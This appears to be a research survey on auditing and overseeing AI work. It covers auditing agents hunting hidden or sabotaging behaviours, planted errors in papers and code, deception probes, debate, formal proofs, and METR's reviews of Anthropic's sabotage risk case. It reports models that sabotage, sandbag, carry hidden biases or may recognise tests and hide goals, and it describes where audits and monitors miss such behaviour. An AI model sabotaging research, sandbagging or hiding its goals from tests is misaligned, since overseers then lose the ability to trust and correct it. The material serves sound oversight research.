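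Treutlein and colleagues found that their AI agent alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two models, which summarised thousands of conversations, left it out. A person caught both models by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, each of which was easy to check.

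Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the risk from 10% to about 4.5% if it catches 58% of such behaviours, but only to about 8% if it catches 22%. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

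### Errors planted in papers and code

The same method can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes in research. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found the most errors in the astrophysics papers, 70.6%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in the machine learning papers, 81.1%.

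False alarms were fairly rare. Of Skepthical's 106 objections to unmodified copies of the astrophysics papers, AI judges and automatic checks found three clearly wrong. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An author can usually tolerate false alarms because each one points to something specific in the paper, but errors that no reviewer mentions are more dangerous.

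A reviewer did not always use a check that was available to it. When reviewing astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, and with detailed instructions it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7%. In machine learning, requiring this reading made no clear difference, probably because the models had already learned more of that field's literature in training.

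Omissions are particularly hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

*Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports a similar pattern in experiment code. Researchers made altered versions of nine machine learning projects, each with a hidden change that reversed a main finding. One project had shown that a model can pass a liking for owls to another model through unrelated strings of numbers. The altered version used different animals and a tenth of the training data, and the effect vanished. Nothing in the program was broken, and a reader could take both changes for ordinary choices.

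The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated an altered project as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time. Its first suggested fix was right for 42% of the altered projects. The human auditors, who had AI help and about two hours for each project, did slightly worse. There were 31 of them, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). Gemini found nearly all the errors in the code's logic when allowed five suggestions, but every type of auditor missed four of the bad design choices more than 80% of the time.

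Most of the auditors were too suspicious because honest projects also contain odd choices. AI-written experiment code therefore meets the criterion when the risk is ordinary bugs, but much less often when the risk is a flawed experimental design. Newer models may catch more of these flaws, but they may also produce subtler ones.

All these studies measure detection of errors that somebody thought to plant. Litvak notes that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers, so his 71% is useful for comparing reviewers but is a poor estimate of what share of natural errors they would find.

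### Labels for a model's internal features

A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a model that seems to represent something, such as a topic or a tone. An AI system can propose labels for thousands of features. Many of these labels can be wrong without doing harm if researchers use them only to decide what to investigate.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. With ordinary chat alone, the auditing agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent could also see labels for the model's features, some of which mentioned AI governance, it asked the model about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. The agent used the labels to decide what to ask and the model's answers to confirm its suspicion. Averaged over all the behaviours tested, though, access to the labels helped little.

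A label is much weaker evidence when nobody follows it up. Taylor and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for deception. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also fired on the benign models' odd habits, such as double negatives. Conversely, a developer who treated the absence of a flag as proof of honesty could miss a deceptive model.

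### Turning one hard judgement into smaller ones

People may be able to judge parts of research that is too long or too difficult for them to judge as a whole. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, a second criticises it to find the part that matters, and a less capable judge decides. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge with time to check ten random steps has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, but if the critic points it out, the judge has to check only that step.

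The most encouraging recent result is from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge read either the strong model's defence alone or that defence and a response from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic lowered the judge's false accept rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct answers.

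Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the answers themselves much less often after seeing a criticism, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit with less computation.

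Other studies give mixed results for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that in one setting debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% in the same setting, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two sides work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

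*Task decomposition* breaks a question into smaller ones without an opponent. To decide whether a training method makes a model honest, reviewers could ask whether the code matches the description, whether the result holds on new data, and whether the model would behave the same way if it detected that nobody was watching. People can check the code and repeat the test. The last question is about as hard as the original, so decomposition isolates the difficult part without solving it.

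Nobody has a general way to put the answers back together when each is uncertain. Suppose a safety argument needs 100 claims to be true, and reviewers are 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is about 37%. It could be as high as 99% if the errors always occur together, or as low as zero if they never overlap. Reviewers who have checked every claim still have to judge how the errors are related, which may be the hardest question.

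A critic faces a similar problem if it can tell that a long argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step, because it then has nothing specific to show the judge. Theorists have designed forms of debate to deal with such obfuscated arguments, but Elasky and colleagues did not test those forms. Their tasks also had answer keys, and they consider it an open question whether the benefit extends to work without one.

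### What people can prove about an AI system

Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that formal proof also lets people supervise AI work they could never read in full, since they only have to check the statement being proved. He is optimistic about how far this can go, and thinks even values and relationships could in principle have a formal description.

Engineers can already state and prove useful properties of the software around a model, such as that an agent can't open a file without permission. A property like "this system will not seriously harm anyone" is much harder to state for the model itself, because it requires a formal account of harm and of everything the system's actions might affect.

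*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) raises three objections to relying on proofs for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal methods as one approach among several.

He first objects that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof could treat the parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the proof would describe a slightly different system.

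His second objection is that a proof about the real world needs a model of the world, and somebody has to show that this model is accurate. He criticises a proposal to require proof that machines only make DNA that is safe for humans. Biologists don't understand human biology nearly well enough to write the model such a proof would need. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

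Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, much as a user can refuse to run a program that doesn't obviously halt. This works for many machines and programs. For example, an engineer can prove that a controller never runs two motors against each other. But proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server requires an exact description of that server, and no such description exists for people or societies.

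Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because machine learning will remain better at some jobs and people will want to use it for them. Restricting AI to tools that only give advice wouldn't last either, because anyone can write a short program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next step and carries it out.

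AI systems have since made proofs much easier to produce, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. That makes verified software more practical, but it does little to answer his objections about the size of models or the accuracy of world models. For now, proofs can make the software that surrounds and restricts an AI system more reliable, but showing that the model's own decisions are safe requires other evidence.

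### Judging tests and whole safety assessments

Researchers can partly check whether a test measures what matters by planting flaws in models. A good test for deception should flag a model trained to deceive but not an honest model with a strange writing style. Taylor and colleagues' probes failed the second requirement. A test that meets both could still miss kinds of deception that nobody knows how to plant, so these trials are better at ruling out bad tests than at confirming good ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that even its open-ended Petri audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

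Outside reviewers can check parts of an overall safety assessment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about the risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

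METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on whether the same model might deliberately undermine people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model very probably could not hide bad goals from the company's tests, because the model might recognise a test and other observers had seen minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

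Both reviews found weaknesses that Anthropic could correct, which is a good reason to have them. But some of METR's confidence came from what happened after release, and developers don't have that evidence when they decide whether to release a system.

### Rules for relying on AI output

No source sets out rules for when to rely on AI work in alignment research, so the judgments below are inferences from the evidence on each task.

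How much output to request depends on how it will be checked. If people can replay each result, they can ask for as many candidates as they have time to test, even if most will be wrong. If they rely on an imperfect score, they should limit the number of candidates in advance and keep a fresh test for the top scorer, because a longer search finds more of the score's weaknesses. For conceptual questions, a few arguments are better than hundreds because reviewers have time to examine them properly. It also helps to ask the AI system which assumptions each argument needs and what experiment could prove it wrong.

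Accepted results often need another test before anyone builds on them:

- For a reported failure, run the input several times and read the responses.
- For a method that won a search, use data that played no part in choosing it.
- For experiment code, have someone list the necessary controls and design choices before reading it, so that omissions are easier to notice. Then change the most important choice and run the experiment again.
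- For an AI auditor, use both clean models and models with planted flaws, and repeat the trial whenever the auditor or the kind of model it examines changes.

An accepted candidate is enough for decisions that people can easily reverse, such as starting another experiment or repairing a failure they have reproduced. Other decisions need more evidence. Developers should not rely on an audit that found nothing until they know how often it finds planted problems of the kind they fear. They should also compare a test with a method that could fail for different reasons before making the test the standard for later research.

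The strictest rule applies to giving a system powers whose misuse nobody could undo. However many studies support a favourable safety assessment, developers also need evidence that doesn't share those studies' assumptions, and a limit on the damage the system could do if the assessment is wrong. If they can't set such a limit, they should withhold those powers.
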